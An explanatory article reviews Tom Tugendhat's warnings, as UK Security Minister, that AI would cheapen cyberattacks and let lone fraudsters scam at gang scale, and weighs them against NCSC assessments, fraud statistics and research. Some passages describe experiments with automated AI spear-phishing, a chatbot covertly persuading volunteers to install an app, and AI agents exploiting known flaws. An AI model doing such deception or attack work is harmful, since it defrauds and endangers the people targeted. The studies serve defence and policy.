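# Tom Tugendhat on AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud and online harms

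## Tugendhat's role and the crimes he was responsible for

Tom Tugendhat is a British Conservative politician who served as the United Kingdom's Security Minister, a post in the Home Office, from 6 September 2022 to 5 July 2024. The job covered terrorism, hostile states, cybercrime and fraud, and he held it when ChatGPT and similar artificial intelligence (AI) systems first came into wide public use. In 2023 he warned that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and could let a lone fraudster work on the scale of a criminal gang. He also pressed technology companies to accept responsibility for crime on their services, and in November 2023 the government and several large technology companies agreed to the voluntary Online Fraud Charter.

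He came to the subject from defence and foreign affairs. He became an officer in the Army reserve in 2003, served in Iraq as an Arabic-speaking intelligence officer and then in Afghanistan, and later worked as a military assistant to the head of the armed forces. He entered Parliament in 2015 and chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises foreign policy, from 2017 until he became a minister. This background shows in his speeches, in which he treats fraud as a threat to national security and usually proposes remedies that involve allies, whether other governments or private companies.

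After the Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election, he shadowed his old post for four months and then returned to the back benches. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, he has been Shadow Foreign Secretary, the opposition's lead spokesman on foreign affairs, since party leader Kemi Badenoch reshuffled her team on 31 August 2026.

### What the Security Minister controlled

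The official description of the post, *Minister of State (Minister for Security)*, lists five duties: countering terrorism, domestic state threats, cyber crime, economic crime, and serious and organised crime. Fraud came under economic crime.

Tugendhat's cyber role was to tackle criminals. In *Security Minister CYBERUK speech*, he told the government's annual cyber security conference about the National Cyber Crime Unit, regional police units and sanctions on seven Russian cybercriminals. He was also consulting on changes to the Computer Misuse Act, including a power to take over internet domains that criminals use. Defending the country's systems was mostly the responsibility of others. techUK's *CyberUK* (2023) noted that Oliver Dowden, who addressed the same conference, was the lead minister for cyber security. Dowden sat in the Cabinet Office as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster.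 The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gave technical advice.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI policy and online safety, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, was given the job of enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023 against platforms. So although Tugendhat warned about criminal uses of AI, he could not set rules for the companies that built it or fine social media services. He could convene companies and negotiate with them, mainly through the Joint Fraud Taskforce, a group of government, police and industry that he chaired.

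Responsibility for fraud was split between the Home Office and the Treasury, which dealt with banks, and some MPs doubted that the split made sense. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Tim Loughton, a Conservative member, asked Tugendhat on 13 March 2024 whether one minister should lead on fraud across government. Tugendhat said two ministers did it better because the Home Office knew about police, victims and criminality, while the Treasury knew about banking and the movement of money. A month earlier, he had argued in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Economic Crime* (2024), that a single minister would undermine the government's efforts.

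The hearing gave the doubters some evidence. Loughton asked how fraudsters opened the bank accounts that victims paid their savings into. Baroness Vere, the Treasury minister appearing with Tugendhat, replied that the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the banks, was independent, and that a different Treasury minister dealt with it.

Tugendhat did not run the police. Under the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy* (2023), his department set policy, the National Crime Agency (NCA) led operations, the City of London Police coordinated the other forces, and local and regional police carried out the vast majority of investigations. Dame Diana Johnson, then chair of the Home Affairs Committee, asked him several times why the replacement for Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting service, was late. He answered that much of the new capability was already working under the old name. The City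 of London Police had £30 million for the project and was under considerable pressure from ministers, but it needed cooperation from forces that had many other priorities.

The post has changed since Tugendhat held it. Dan Jarvis, the Labour minister who now holds it, works in both the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. *Minister of State (Security Minister)* lists cyber security and cyber crime among his duties, which still include economic crime, "excluding fraud".

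### The crimes and the technology

In phishing, a criminal sends messages while posing as someone the victim trusts, such as their bank, to obtain passwords or money or to trick the victim into installing malicious software. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. By 2023, its makers were selling it as a service to groups without cyber skills, as Tugendhat told the CYBERUK audience.

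A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write, converse and produce computer code. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Such models can draft a phishing email as easily as a business letter. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they didn't.

By the spring of 2023, the Home Office was listing large language models among the tools that helped fraudsters tailor their scams, and it expected deepfakes to make fraud harder to spot. Its list also included older tools such as stolen personal data, bulk text messages and "spoofing", which makes a call appear to come from a genuine UK number. Criminals used one spoofing website, iSpoof, to make about 10 million fraudulent calls in the year to August 2022, about 3.5 million of them in the UK, before an international police operation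 shut it down. The average loss among those who reported being targeted was an estimated £10,000. Criminals could therefore already hire tools for fraud on an industrial scale before ChatGPT existed, which matters when judging how much AI has added.

### How much fraud there was

Tugendhat said in *Fraud and AI*, an October 2023 speech at the defence and security think tank RUSI, that fraud made up around 40% of all estimated crime in the United Kingdom. The underlying figure covers only England and Wales and comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which the Home Office used to estimate that there were 3.7 million frauds in 2022, over 40% of all crime. The Home Office also said that less than 1% of police resources went on fraud.

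The 40% comes from a survey that interviews a sample of the public, so it includes frauds that nobody reported. After Tugendhat described the results as "reported crime", Duncan Tessier, the Home Office's director for economic crime, had to explain this to the Home Affairs Committee. Tessier said that only about 15% of frauds reach Action Fraud. The survey also counts each incident equally, however much money was lost. According to the Home Office, 36% of incidents involved no financial loss, while the 0.5% that cost the victim more than £10,000 made up an estimated 29% of all the money lost.

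According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the interviews cover people aged 16 and over in ordinary households and exclude crimes against companies and public bodies. A ransomware attack on a hospital is therefore not counted in the 40%. For businesses, Tugendhat used a separate government survey from April 2023, in which 32% reported at least one cyber breach in the previous year. An estimated 11% had been victims of a cybercrime, at a cost of around £15,000 each.

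Tugendhat also regularly said that about 70% of fraud had a link abroad. The estimate came from the City of London Police, and the Home Office worded it cautiously, saying that over 70% of fraud against UK victims "could have an international component". That includes cases in which people in Britain worked with partners overseas, so it does not mean that 70% of fraudsters were beyond the reach of British police. Tugendhat still had good reason to cite the figure when he argued for international cooperation, since there was only one successful prosecution for every 1,000 estimated frauds.

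Most fraud was also "cyber-enabled", meaning an old crime that offenders commit with the help of computers and networks. The Home Office found that most frauds took place at least partly online. The share of frauds that were "authorised", meaning that the fraudster persuaded the victim to make the payment, rose from an estimated 44% in the year to March 2020 to 54% two years later. Banks had become better at blocking payments that customers knew nothing about, so criminals turned to manipulating customers. AI that writes fluent, personal messages would seem to be most useful for this kind of fraud.

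The latest official estimates are higher, with the ONS estimating 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, about 46% of the 9.7 million incidents in its headline measure of crime. Fraud rose by 11% on the year before because of an increase in bank and credit account fraud. Computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, rose by 23% to 817,000 incidents but was 54% below its level in the year to March 2017. For households, at least, fraud accounts for much more of the growth since Tugendhat's time in office than hacking does.

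Tugendhat's brief covered online child sexual exploitation as well as financial crime. In *Security Minister's PIER annual conference speech*, he said that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had received over 32 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2022, 21 million of them from Facebook. Companies file these reports, so a large number can be a sign of diligence, and he suspected other companies of reporting far too little.

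### The Fraud Strategy of May 2023

The government published its fraud strategy on 3 May 2023. Its statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), promised more than 50 actions to pursue fraudsters, block scams before they reached the public, and help people recognise and report them. Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, signed the strategy's foreword, and Tugendhat was responsible for delivering much of it.

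The Home Office planned a National Fraud Squad with over 400 new investigators, a ban on cold calls selling financial products, and a ban on SIM farms, which criminals use to send thousands of scam texts at once. The Online Safety Bill, then before Parliament, would impose duties on technology companies, which would also make voluntary commitments. Officials also planned to publish figures on how much fraud each platform carried, hoping that embarrassment would help push companies to act.

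The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy* aimed to cut fraud by 10% from 2019 levels by December 2024, from about 3.7 million incidents a year to 3.33 million.

| Period | Estimated frauds, England and Wales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2020 | 3.7 million | Home Office |
| 2022 | 3.7 million | Home Office |
| Year to March 2024 | 3.2 million | ONS |
| 2024, the target year | 4.1 million | Neighbourhood Watch, from ONS data |
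| Year to March 2025 | 4.2 million | ONS |
| Year to June 2026 | 4.5 million | ONS |

For a time the government appeared on course to meet its target for cutting fraud from the 2019 level. Tugendhat cited a 13% fall at RUSI and again in March 2024, and credited both companies and the government. When Johnson suggested at the Home Affairs Committee that this was a little complacent, Tugendhat put the fall at "a little over a tenth" but insisted that fraud was going down. The estimate for 2024, however, was 33% higher than the year before and about a tenth above the 2019 level.

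It is hard to say under which government the rise began. Interviewers ask about the twelve months before each interview, so the estimate for 2024 includes frauds from 2023, when Tugendhat was in office. The totals also do not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not, so they can show that the target was missed but not whether AI contributed.

### His main statements

- 20 April 2023, CYBERUK conference, Belfast: Tugendhat warns that AI will cut the cost of cyberattacks.
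- 23 May 2023, online harms conference of the Policing Institute for the Eastern Region: Tugendhat attacks the plans of Meta, Facebook's owner, for end-to-end encryption, which lets only sender and recipient read a message.
- 26 September 2023, International Security Expo: Tugendhat (2023), in *Security Minister speech at International Security Expo*, calls for work with private companies on AI safety measures.
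- 31 October 2023, RUSI, on the eve of the AI Safety Summit: Tugendhat warns that AI could let individuals run scams on the scale of gangs.
- November 2023, Parliament: he gives evidence to an inquiry into ransomware.
- 30 November 2023: the government and large technology firms agree the Online Fraud Charter.
- 11–12 March 2024, Global Fraud Summit, Lancaster House, London: the UK hosts governments, police and companies, mostly from countries whose citizens are the victims.
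- 13 March 2024, Home Affairs Committee: he tells MPs that technology companies are not all taking enough responsibility for fraud.

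## Would AI make cyberattacks cheaper and easier?

At the CYBERUK conference in Belfast in April 2023, Tugendhat said that cyberattacks work when they find vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way it is set up, that an outsider can use to do things like read private files or take over a machine. Looking for these flaws has traditionally taken skill and time. Tugendhat predicted that AI would automate the search and so reduce the "cost and complication" of attacks.

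Tugendhat left his listeners to infer that if an attack costs less and needs less skill, people who could not have managed one before can now try, and experienced criminals can attack more often. A tool that finds flaws quickly wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because it could still be useful only to experts, and defenders can use it to repair the flaws first.

Earlier in the speech Tugendhat said that "the barriers to entry have come down", referring to the sale of ransomware as a service rather than to AI. He called this a "democratisation of crime" and traced the business model to WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted the NHS in 2017. According to UK Parliament's *How big a threat is ransomware to the UK's national security?*, North Korea was responsible for WannaCry, which affected over 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries. The barriers he described had therefore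 already fallen without large language models. His claim about AI was a prediction, and growth in ransomware since 2023 would not be enough to confirm it.

### His case against stopping AI development

Some people wanted to halt the technology that spring. The Jersey Evening Post's report on the speech, *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on AI, says security minister*, noted that Italy had announced a temporary block on ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop for at least six months from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

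Tugendhat said he understood the calls to stop AI development, but that this was no more possible than for Parliament to "write laws against maths". He also pointed to rival states, noting that Vladimir Putin had said whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that China had vast data sets and great determination. He said Britain was one of the few liberal democracies, besides the United States, that could credibly help to lead, and he thought AI threatened authoritarian control as well as serving it. He added that AI was useful for defence. In Ukraine, it was already picking out malicious Russian activity from huge volumes of data, and in Britain it might help to uncover people grooming children.

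Tugendhat did not claim that AI was safe. He wanted researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and interests, before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He described AGI as superintelligent computers that learn and develop autonomously. He wanted a "national mission" to solve alignment, and compared attempts to stop AI to King Canute trying to turn back the tide.

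Supporters of a pause had a good answer to the line about maths. The open letter asked for a delay in training the largest models, which requires many specialised chips in large data centres. Governments can find and regulate data centres in a way that they cannot regulate ideas. The supporters' strongest reply rests on Tugendhat's own condition that AGI be controllable by the time it arrives. To meet that condition when nobody knows how long the research will take, someone must be able to slow development if the research falls behind. Reaching AGI before Russia and China would be of little use if the winner couldn't control it. Tugendhat proposed more research but no means of delay.

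His argument is stronger against a pause limited to Britain, or even to the West, since criminals and hostile states would keep using models built elsewhere. A 2026 commentary for RUSI reported that a Chinese company, 360 Digital Security Group, had made significant progress on its own system for discovering vulnerabilities. An effective pause would have needed China's agreement and a way to check compliance. The question of control is still open, however. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Prime Minister told MPs "we're at the tipping point". Burnham was citing a warning from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, that AI could advance faster than humans can control it.

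### Ransomware and the Home Office's record

On 15 November 2023 Tugendhat gave evidence on ransomware to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, with Dowden and Lindy Cameron, then chief executive of the NCSC. The chair, Margaret Beckett, asked why the UK was one of the most targeted countries in the world. Tugendhat said that many criminals can communicate in English, and that Britain's open banking system lets them move a ransom quickly out of the country's jurisdiction. Cameron put more weight on where the attackers were, saying that Russia had many people with the right skills and that they could act with impunity.

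If language is part of the explanation, AI should matter a good deal, because a chatbot lets an attacker who writes poor English send a convincing message. It should also expose countries whose languages few criminals speak. Tugendhat did not mention AI during the session, although he had given a whole speech on AI and fraud two weeks earlier. Dowden said that the country was "just at the foothills" of AI's effect on both attack and defence. Cameron mentioned AI twice, saying that people training AI models were interested in the personal data that councils hold, and that the NCSC had pressed at the AI Safety Summit for AI services to be secure by design.

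The committee was more interested in whether the Home Office was doing its job. Lord Sarfraz said the Home Secretary had made no speech or statement on cyber security or ransomware for a year. Tugendhat conceded that there had been no statement, but pointed to sanctions on Russian criminals, a declaration on ransom payments that 47 countries had signed in Washington that month, and an interview he had given to MSNBC. He said he was "not content with where the pack is", although he was content that Britain was at or near the front of it.

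In its December report, the committee warned of a "high risk" that the country would face a "catastrophic ransomware attack at any moment", according to The Record, a cyber security news site. It described the Home Office's public output on ransomware as "almost nonexistent" compared with its output on small boats, and said that Suella Braverman, by then the former Home Secretary, had shown "no interest" in the subject. Public output is a crude measure of a department whose work on ransomware is partly secret, but the committee also found that the responsible agencies lacked the resources and capability to respond adequately, according to its press notice on WiredGov. It wanted ministers to move the lead role on ransomware out of the Home Office. The Record reported that the government refused in March 2024, saying its existing regulations and cyber strategy were sufficient.

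### What the NCSC expected

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), published nine months after the Belfast speech, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and that it lowered the barrier for novice criminals. That is close to Tugendhat's conclusion, but the NCSC gave different reasons. It expected AI to help beginners most with phishing, by removing the spelling and translation mistakes that give fake messages away. It expected the search for vulnerabilities, which was central to Tugendhat's argument, to still depend on human experts in the near term.

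The NCSC rated how much it expected AI to help each kind of attacker. Its grades, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
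| Malware and code that exploits flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices gain more than organised criminals on malware, which seems to conflict with the NCSC's statement that only people who were already capable would gain much there. This is probably because the NCSC expected skilled groups to build AI-enabled tools and sell them. If so, AI would speed up the trade in criminal services that Tugendhat had described, and novices would still depend on experts.

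By the following year the NCSC had moved closer to his account. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), it said that the most significant development would probably come from AI that helped people find flaws and write code to exploit them. It added that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC also said that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved, a forecast that can now be checked.

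### What AI could do by 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which governments took as a sign that AI was becoming much better at finding flaws in software. New Zealand's cyber security agency said in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that this ability would help software developers but would also let attackers exploit systems faster and on a larger scale. The RUSI commentary noted that OpenAI had already introduced a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and argued that such capabilities were likely to spread.

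British ministers were soon saying that much of what Tugendhat had predicted was already happening. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote on 15 April that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing. They said new models were becoming able to find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them, work that used to need "rare expertise". In a later speech, the minister Liz Lloyd said that AI was already lowering the barrier to entry for sophisticated attacks, almost the same words Tugendhat had used about ransomware three years earlier.

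There is no longer serious doubt that AI can do much more of an attacker's work than it could in 2023, and test results support this. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the AI Security Institute said that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. At the start of December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC went further in the title of a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

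It is less clear how much skill attackers still need. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. If he is right, AI has so far made experts more productive rather than turning beginners into experts. That would support Tugendhat's point about cost more than his point about how many people can carry out attacks.

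Defenders have gained too. Richard Horne, who now runs the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux operating system had repaired more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look on everyone else's machines. Dowden had told the ransomware inquiry that the best single remedy for cyber security would be for everyone to update their software as soon as they were notified. AI makes that advice more urgent, but also harder to follow because so many updates arrive at once.

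### Whether attacks have become more frequent

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had used AI agents built on security-testing software in incidents at organisations in several sectors. The agents were faster and more thorough than people working unaided, and cheaper to run in large numbers. The NCSC said explicitly that the technology was reducing attackers' costs, which is the closest to direct confirmation of what Tugendhat told the CYBERUK audience.

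The "marked rise" is not quantified, however, and some of it may reflect easier detection, because the present generation of agents is noisy and defenders notice them easily. The usual statistics do not show how much of the rise is real. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the NCSC classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review as nationally significant, but that count includes all attacks, whether or not they used AI, and the review came out before the rise began. The 23% increase in computer misuse against households also covers a period that ended in June 2026.

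Three weeks before the NCSC reported the rise, Martin had written that experts saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both can be true, because the agents mostly used flaws that were already known. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

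This is the main reason for doubting that AI has changed much, and it has some merit. An organisation that installs its updates and controls who can log in has little need for a special defence against AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes Horne as saying that far too many significant incidents are still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place". But this does little to undermine Tugendhat's forecast, since he predicted cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack. In the same speech he said that the vast majority of cyberattacks were simple and that a few simple steps could prevent them. Many organisations had got away with not taking those steps because nobody had bothered to look for their weaknesses. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an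 agent in minutes.

### Damage and the attack on the benefits system

There is much less evidence that AI has made attacks more harmful. In spring 2025 attackers hit Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods, and Marks & Spencer could not take online clothing orders for weeks. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, warned that the growth of AI would make attacks more frequent and more sophisticated. But Reuters' *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says* (2025) gives no indication that AI played a part in the attacks on the shops.

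The most prominent British case was an attack on 26 November 2026 on the Department for Work and Pensions, which McFadden by then ran. The department, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported on 2 December that the online service for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was running again, while those for pensions and disability payments remained offline.

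Ministers were inconsistent about how sure they were that AI was involved. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported that Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools, and McFadden said his department believed they had been used. Nobody in government had named a suspect, identified the agency that made the assessment, or explained whether AI had advised human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

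The softer wording is safer to rely on. Speed alone is poor evidence of AI, since WannaCry spread so far without it in 2017. The attack also isn't yet evidence against the NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because people may have directed it throughout. The known harm is that important public services were unavailable for several days, partly because of the department's own precautions. Some of the affected systems held personal data, but the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken it.

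Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government already knew that those defences were weak. It had aimed to make all public bodies resilient to known vulnerabilities and common attack methods by 2030, a target Cameron described as "really stretching" at the 2023 ransomware hearing. In January 2026 ministers admitted that they could not meet it.

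## Would AI let individuals run scams on the scale of gangs?

Tugendhat set out his main argument about AI and fraud at RUSI on 31 October 2023, saying that AI would make scams more realistic and greatly increase their scale. He put the point about scale as a fear rather than a forecast, saying he did not want individuals to be able "to pull off sophisticated scams at the scale of organised criminal gangs". As an example, he said the Artful Dodger, Dickens's young pickpocket, might have "coded up into Al Capone".

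Most of Tugendhat's examples were about how realistic AI can make scams. They are not necessarily evidence that AI would let individuals run scams on the scale of gangs, because a scam can become more convincing without taking any less work.

FraudGPT was a chatbot on sale on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software. Tugendhat said only that it "claims to be able" to write phishing emails in the style of the victim's bank and suggest where to put the malicious links. He was repeating an advertisement, and people who sell tools to criminals have good reason to exaggerate. Whether FraudGPT worked has turned out not to matter much, because ordinary chatbots can do the same job.

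His next example was a picture of Pope Francis in a fashionable puffer jacket, made with the image generator Midjourney. Tugendhat had thought he couldn't be fooled online until he learned it was fake. But he had only glanced at a funny picture with nothing at stake, whereas a fraudster has to persuade someone to hand over money.

He also cited faked audio from Slovakia's election that September, in which a prominent politician, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Hundreds of thousands of people heard it, Tugendhat said, and "who knows how many votes it changed". Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, finished about five percentage points behind the winner. Neither the result nor the size of the audience shows how many votes the clip changed. Many listeners may not have believed it or may already have made up their minds, and nobody can observe how they would have voted without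 it.

Tugendhat had also been worried about elections in April, when he said at CYBERUK that language models could imitate credible news sources and that deepfakes would increase the danger to democracy. He also said that AI was already "committing fraud". By October he was more careful, conceding that "relatively few AI-powered scams have come to light so far".

### Why cheap conversations matter

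Tugendhat explained the economics of fraud to the Home Affairs Committee in March 2024, although he did not connect it to AI. He said that emails promising people millions of pounds, which people assume are a joke, help fraudsters choose their targets. Fraudsters waste no time on people who ignore the message, and anyone who replies has shown a willingness to believe something improbable.

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley published the original analysis, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, in 2012. Herley pointed out that fraudsters have a problem with false positives, people they attack who yield nothing. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explained that dealing with people who answer takes more work than sending the emails, and some of them realise it is a scam and drop out without paying. An absurd opening message deters most of those who would drop out later.

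A conversation is worthwhile for a fraudster if the chance of payment times the sum taken is greater than the cost of the conversation. If a successful scam brings in £1,000 and a conversation takes £20 worth of the fraudster's time, the target must have more than a 2% chance of paying. If AI cuts the cost to 50p, any chance above 0.05% is enough. The table applies this calculation to 100,000 people, and all its numbers are invented.

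| Type of target | People | Chance of paying | Average result at £20 a conversation | Average result at 50p a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 200 | 5% | £30 profit | £49.50 profit |
| Fairly trusting | 2,000 | 1% | £10 loss | £9.50 profit |
| Wary | 20,000 | 0.1% | £19 loss | 50p profit |
| Very wary | 77,800 | 0.01% | £19.90 loss | 40p loss |

If each conversation costs the fraudster £20, only 200 people are worth pursuing, and about 10 of them pay. At 50p, 22,200 people are worth pursuing and about 50 pay. The number of targets rises 111-fold but the number of victims only fivefold, because the new targets are harder to fool. The fraudster also has less need for an absurd email to put off sceptics, since talking to those who reply to a plausible one costs very little. Cheaper conversations could therefore make scams more convincing as well as more numerous.

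The example leaves out the cost of collecting the money. A fraudster also has to obtain bank accounts that the police cannot trace and to launder the proceeds. A language model does not obviously make either much cheaper, and gangs are already good at both.

### How convincing AI-written messages are

When Tugendhat spoke at RUSI in 2023, the evidence suggested that AI was still worse than a skilled person at writing phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, published that August, 30–44% of recipients clicked links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people designed using established rules of persuasion.

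A year later the gap seemed to have closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Their software searched the web for each person in the AI groups, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an email without human help. The AI emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as an expert's emails, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

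The comparison was not quite even, because the expert wrote one message for a whole group while the AI tailored each of its messages. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could also differ considerably. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it is not a second test.

The difference in labour was clearer. Researching and writing a personal email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost around four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the software would cost about $16,000 and that a fraudster would need to target between roughly 2,900 and 54,000 people to break even, depending on how many clicks led to money. But they left out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment, which matters most in Herley's account, so their estimates of profit are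 probably too high.

Heiding then worked with Reuters to test chatbot-written emails on 108 older Americans, and about 11% clicked on them, according to the report carried by Carrier Management (2025). Reporters had picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, as a criminal might, but included no human-written emails for comparison. The test therefore shows that chatbot-written emails can fool some older people, but not whether they do so better than emails written by a person.

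The best evidence comes from a much larger experiment at a German university. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on 7,741 staff during the university's security training. AI-personalised messages drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, while generic messages drew clicks from about 4%, whether written by a person or an AI. AI therefore helped by making it easier to tailor each message, and better prose alone made no visible difference.

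A human researcher did much better than the AI, getting 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, but spent seven minutes on each email, or nearly half an hour of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. Writing the email personally is therefore still more effective against one particular victim, but AI is more economical for a fraudster who will take anybody's money.

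| Experiment | People | Generic emails | AI-written emails | Human-designed emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Reuters and Heiding, 2025 | 108 | Not tested | About 11% | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | About 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable. The German staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful, and the researchers used only models they could run on their own hardware. Both choices suggest a real attacker could do better. However, the researchers also arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, and a real attacker would still have to turn a click into stolen money.

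In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred HK$200 million, about £20 million, after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. The case strongly supports Tugendhat's point about realism, but it was a single elaborate fraud against a carefully chosen target, so it is little evidence of whether one person can run thousands of scams.

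### Can one person replace a gang?

The best evidence on scale comes from romance-baiting, in which fraudsters spend weeks befriending or courting someone by text before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates in South-East Asia run these scams from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked.

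In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust, using scripts. A chatbot could take over this work most easily. To test how well one would do, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%.

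This result has limitations. The human partners had six hours of training and none of a real scammer's experience, the sample was tiny, and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings. Still, the volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive". The AI can evidently keep up the friendly conversation these scams depend on.

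Yet the syndicates had not replaced their workers. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies. The syndicates were still only running small trials of using it to let one worker chat with several victims at once. Insiders said trafficked labour remained cheaper than paying for AI, and the syndicates always gave the final stage, when the victim pays, to senior staff.

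So far, AI has mainly made gangs more effective. This does not refute Tugendhat, because a lone fraudster has no captive workforce and would gain more from a cheap substitute for one. Other parts of the business are already for sale, and one former worker said that a copy of a fake investment website cost just over $200. AI could plausibly let one person hold as many conversations as a gang, but that person would still have to persuade victims to pay and then launder the money, so they would not necessarily steal as much.

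### What the national figures show

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026), a report on figures from the banking trade body. Losses from authorised frauds, where the victim makes the payment, rose 19% to £576.4 million (UK Finance, 2026). In the first half of 2026 they reached £316 million, 22% more than in the same period a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

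UK Finance said AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Some of the figures are consistent with this, as losses rose in 2025 by 40% for investment fraud and 23% for romance fraud, both of which depend on winning a victim's trust.

Other details fit less well. Authorised cases rose by only 7%, so larger losses per case explain more of the increase than extra cases. If cheap AI conversations had already drawn in many new victims, the number of cases should have grown faster. Losses to criminals posing as banks, the police or other organisations fell by 12%, although cloned voices and fluent messages should make this impersonation easier. Only 1% of authorised cases began with an email, so the phishing experiments above are a poor guide to this kind of fraud.

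Neither the Crime Survey nor UK Finance separately counts frauds that used AI, and victims often cannot tell whether it was used. Even a perfect count would include many scams that the same criminals would have carried out without AI.

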